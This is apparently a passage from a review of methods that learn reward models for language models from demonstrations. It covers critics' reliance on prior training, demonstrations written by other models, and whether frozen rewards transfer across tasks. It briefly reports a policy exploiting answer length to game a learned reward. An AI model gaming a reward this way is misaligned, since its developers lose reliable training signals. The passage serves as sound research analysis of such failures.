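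A reasoning critic can check arithmetic because it learned arithmetic in earlier training. It can also compare the learner's answer with the expert's answer to the same question. If both end in the same number, the critic can declare a tie without solving the problem, and a tie earns the learner more than an even chance of a correct-looking guess. The demonstrations show which questions matter and what a good answer looks like, but the critic already had much of the knowledge of what makes an answer correct. Similarly, PARED relies on Gemma's notion of helpfulness, and R-AIRL takes its labels from the expert's final answers. This is a mixed result for human values. A capable critic could notice that two pieces of advice differ in kindness as well as in grammar, but its idea of kindness would come largely from its earlier training.

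It also matters who wrote the demonstrations. People wrote the bug fixes, the stories and the GSM8K solutions. GPT-4 wrote Sun and van der Schaar's demonstrations, o4-mini wrote those for the flawed check, and language models wrote the reasoning in R-AIRL's other two datasets. Despite their paper's title, Wiliński and colleagues used no human demonstrations; GPT-5.1 wrote one set and DeepSeek-V3.2 the other. PARED's reward for children therefore reflects how GPT-5.1 writes when prompted to address a child. It can be a useful training target, but it is evidence about children's interests only to the extent that GPT-5.1 already serves them. Success with model-written demonstrations, like success with the trained agents used as experts in robot tasks, is little evidence of how a method would cope with human failings.

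### Frozen rewards on new policies and new tasks

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it in a changed environment. None of these language-model studies includes an equivalent test, such as training a new model from scratch on a frozen reward in a task the demonstrations didn't cover.

Fanconi and colleagues used frozen reward models, built on two other language models, to choose among 16 answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each reward model on one of three datasets (school mathematics, medicine or a broad set of science questions) and tested it on all three. All 18 combinations improved on a random choice, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points, including the 12 in which the reward model was tested on a different dataset from the one it had trained on.

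A reward learned from medical reasoning improved performance on school mathematics by 13.0 points, exactly as much as one learned from school mathematics. This is evidence that something in the reward carries over between subjects, though it is hard to say what. In three other places, rewards from different datasets also produced identical gains, which may be coincidence or a copying error. If the figures are right, the reward may partly respond to general signs of a sound answer, such as a complete argument in the expected format.

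Choosing among 16 answers is also an easier test of a reward than training a model on it. The reward only has to rank answers the model would have written anyway, whereas training pushes the model toward whatever scores highest. For example, PARED's frozen reward failed on the same model and prompts it was learned from once training could exploit length. Without the length feature, the frozen reward held up during training, but again on the same model and the same kind of prompt. When Wiliński and colleagues applied PARED to another model and another dataset, they fitted a new discriminator each time, so those experiments test the method for learning a reward, not whether a learned reward transfers.

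VARL's discriminator trains alongside its learner throughout, and Damani and colleagues report no test of it on another model. RARO's critic would be awkward to freeze and reuse as a reward, because in training it scores the learner's answer by comparing it with an expert's answer to the same question. On a new task, someone would have to supply expert answers or have the critic compare the learner's answers with each other, as it did in the tournament.
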